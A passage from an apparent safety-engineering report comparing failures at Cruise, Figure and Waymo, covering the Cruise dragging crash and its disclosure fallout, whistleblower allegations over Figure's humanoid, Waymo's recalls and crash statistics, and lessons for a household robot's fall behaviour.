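The car might also have avoided hitting her at all. Its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before the Nissan struck her, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them. When she entered the Cruise car's lane, 0.78 seconds before it reached her, immediate braking would still have prevented contact. Some Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track her through such an accident, but the engineering firm thought at least some human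 drivers would have braked or swerved.

After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations to estimate how often such a crash could happen. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) puts the rate at one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At 15 miles an hour, that is 1.5 to 15 collisions per 10 million robot-hours. Even the lower rate is above the EU's indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours, though the two are not directly comparable because many of these collisions would not be fatal.

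Cruise was unlikely to discover a problem this rare by driving. According to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Over five million miles, the chance of at least one such collision is 39% at the higher of Cruise's two rates and 5% at the lower. At either rate, Cruise would more likely have had no such collision, and without one it could not have learned from its driving record what the car did with a person underneath it.

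Earlier warnings had been general and had not pointed to dragging. That summer, a week after Cruise won a further approval, one of its cars collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger, and the state asked the company to scale back its operations. Cruise's search for hazards failed because it should have included a person on the ground after a collision. Cruise could have used the data review and simulations it ran in October to examine this case before the release, if someone had thought to ask about it, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

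The defect would also have mattered more as the company grew. At Cruise's rates, Waymo's cars would have had between three and 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles they had covered by June 2026.

### What the crash cost Cruise, and what its silence cost

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV announced that it was suspending Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. In November it recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems and prepared an update that would have kept the car still (Cruise, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023).

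The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for two reasons. It considered the cars unsafe for the public, based on their performance, as CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reported. It also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, according to Times of San Diego. In its order, the DMV objected in particular that Cruise had not disclosed the pullover at a meeting on 3 October.

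More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that meeting. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the Cruise team had planned to play a 45-second video without describing what it showed. The internet connection probably interfered with the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had dragged the woman. The department learned about the dragging from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. The firm concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, though it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the department failed to notice the dragging. This conclusion calls for some caution because Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, it did not interview the regulators, and the safety of the cars was outside its remit. Cruise later agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal charge,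 according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

| Consequence | Crash or disclosures? |
|---|---|
| Recall of 950 systems | The crash, since the defect existed whatever Cruise told regulators |
| Suspension of the California permits | Both |
| Pause of the whole driverless fleet | Both, as Cruise cited its new risk estimate and the suspension |
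| Departure of 11 employees involved in the briefings | Mainly the disclosures |
| $500,000 settlement | The disclosures |
| Cancelled expansion and the loss of 24% of jobs | Both, and impossible to separate |

The last row comes from Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), which also reported that the chief executive had resigned and that Cruise had dismissed nine executives.

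The state could have suspended Cruise's permits even if the company had been open from the start, because the state's safety complaint did not depend on what Cruise disclosed. But openness might have led to a shorter or narrower suspension. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, also opened an inquiry into whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and its aftermath had set Cruise back a year by then, but they do not fully explain the closure.

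### The allegations against Figure

The case against Figure involves a safety warning but no accident. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

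Gruendel's central warning was about the Figure 02, the company's second humanoid, which he alleges produced more than enough force in tests to fracture a human skull (*‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, citing the court filing). He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He alleges that Figure cut back his safety plan in September 2025. That month, a funding round valued the company at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024 (Ngo (2025), *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could 'fracture*).

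Figure denies the claims and says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and will contest the suit. He is seeking damages, so both sides have a stake in their version of events. The timing of the dismissal fits his account but doesn't prove it, since a company can fire a safety engineer for ordinary reasons the same week the engineer complains. A company can also have good reasons to trim a safety plan, for example if a measure costs a lot and prevents very little.

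If the force measurements are accurate, the robot can fracture an adult's skull and belongs in the top severity class, and a toddler would be in even more danger. The measurements do not show how often the arm would swing near someone's head, or whether a separate safety function would stop it. Figure could therefore have had a sound argument for continuing, but only one based on limited exposure or dependable protection. A company would normally set these out in its plan for reducing risk, so the claim that executives cut the plan back matters more than the claim that the robot could fracture a skull.

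The household manufacturer could protect itself against this kind of dispute by keeping the original safety plan in its decision record, along with each later change, the reason for it and who approved it. An outsider could then check whether a measure was dropped because of evidence or because of a launch date. The safety lead should also be able to take an objection directly to the people who approve the release. According to the complaint, Gruendel took his warnings to Figure's chief executive. In a young company, the chief executive often has the most to gain from an early launch.

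### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has the best record of the four companies, but it has still had to correct its cars several times in 2026. A company that owns its cars can carry out a recall by notifying the regulator and updating the software, without asking customers to bring the cars back.

In May Waymo recalled its fleet after one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over incidents involving closed freeway lanes. It issued another recall in the autumn, after 11 more lane incidents in 40 days.

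These cases can be read in Waymo's favour. It has a process for spotting new risks in service, the flooded car had no passenger, and Waymo says that the autumn incidents hurt nobody. A death or a severe injury forced the changes at Uber and Cruise, whereas Waymo was reacting to incidents that could have become severe. A manufacturer should want its monitoring to catch problems at that stage.

But the correction in June did not solve the problem, so the failure was in checking the repair. This check is feasible because the incidents were so frequent. At 11 incidents in 40 days, there is only about a 5% chance of going 11 days without an incident if a repair has no effect. So Waymo could have good evidence within two weeks that a new repair has some effect. To show that it has cut the rate to a tenth, Waymo would need about 110 days without an incident. Both figures assume as much freeway driving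 past as many construction sites as before. California barred the driverless cars from its freeways in November, so Waymo has to collect that evidence elsewhere or with a person at the wheel.

The lack of injuries is less reassuring, because eleven entries without one are consistent with an injury risk of up to 24% per entry. The state therefore had good reason to act before it knew how often workers could get out of the way.

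### What Waymo's statistics show about deaths

Waymo's figures to June 2026 imply about three crashes with serious injury or death over 271 million miles, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. Even with so few crashes, the gap is far too large to be luck. If the human comparison is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%, allowing for chance variation in Waymo's count.

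The figures show much less about deaths, because they count serious injuries and deaths together. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance at the average rate RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each of Waymo's three serious crashes had killed one person, its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, and the company could still truthfully report 95% fewer serious crashes.

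Even if none of the three was fatal, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. That average is a poor comparison, since it includes rural roads and other places where Waymo does not drive. Expressed per hour, the upper bound would be about 1.7 deaths per 10 million robot-hours, still above the EU's indicative figure.

It is reasonable to expect deaths to fall along with serious injuries, because hard impacts cause both. A car that brakes earlier and never drives drunk should have fewer of each. This inference is more convincing for the kinds of accident human drivers already have than for new kinds, such as a driverless car entering a closed freeway lane where people are working. To show directly that its cars cause 95% fewer deaths than the human average, Waymo would need to drive about 5.5 billion miles without a death, some 20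 times what it had driven by June.

### How the failures compare

More testing would have helped some of these companies much more than others.

| Company | Step that failed | Would more driving or operation have revealed the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Designing for a known hazard | It already had, since operators kept meeting people who crossed anywhere |
| Cruise | Searching for what could go wrong after a collision | Probably not for tens of millions of miles |
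| Figure, if the allegations are true | Acting on a severity rating | No need, since a force test had revealed it |
| Waymo | Checking that a repair worked | Yes, and it did |

Only Cruise was short of data, and it could have got what it needed from staged or simulated collisions. At Uber and, by Gruendel's account, at Figure, employees had the important information but could not get the design or launch plan changed to reflect it. To prevent failures like these two, a company needs someone with the authority to delay a release, because more operating data would only have confirmed what employees already knew.

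Uber's and Cruise's cars also both responded to emergencies in a way that made sense for common events but failed in the rare one. Uber's held off braking, which avoids needless jolts, and Cruise's pulled over, which keeps a damaged car out of traffic. The household robot could easily have a similar flaw. If it falls on a toddler and then gets up in its usual way, by pushing with its hands and knees, it may press its weight into the child's chest.

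Cruise's remedy, staying still, would be unsafe for a 60 kg robot that has fallen on a small child. Its weight can stop the child from breathing, and a parent may not be able to lift it. The engineers would have to find a movement that takes the weight off without first pressing down anywhere, and test it on a weighted dummy in many positions. The 6,600 deliberate falls already planned would be a good opportunity to do this, as long as each test continues after the robot reaches the floor.
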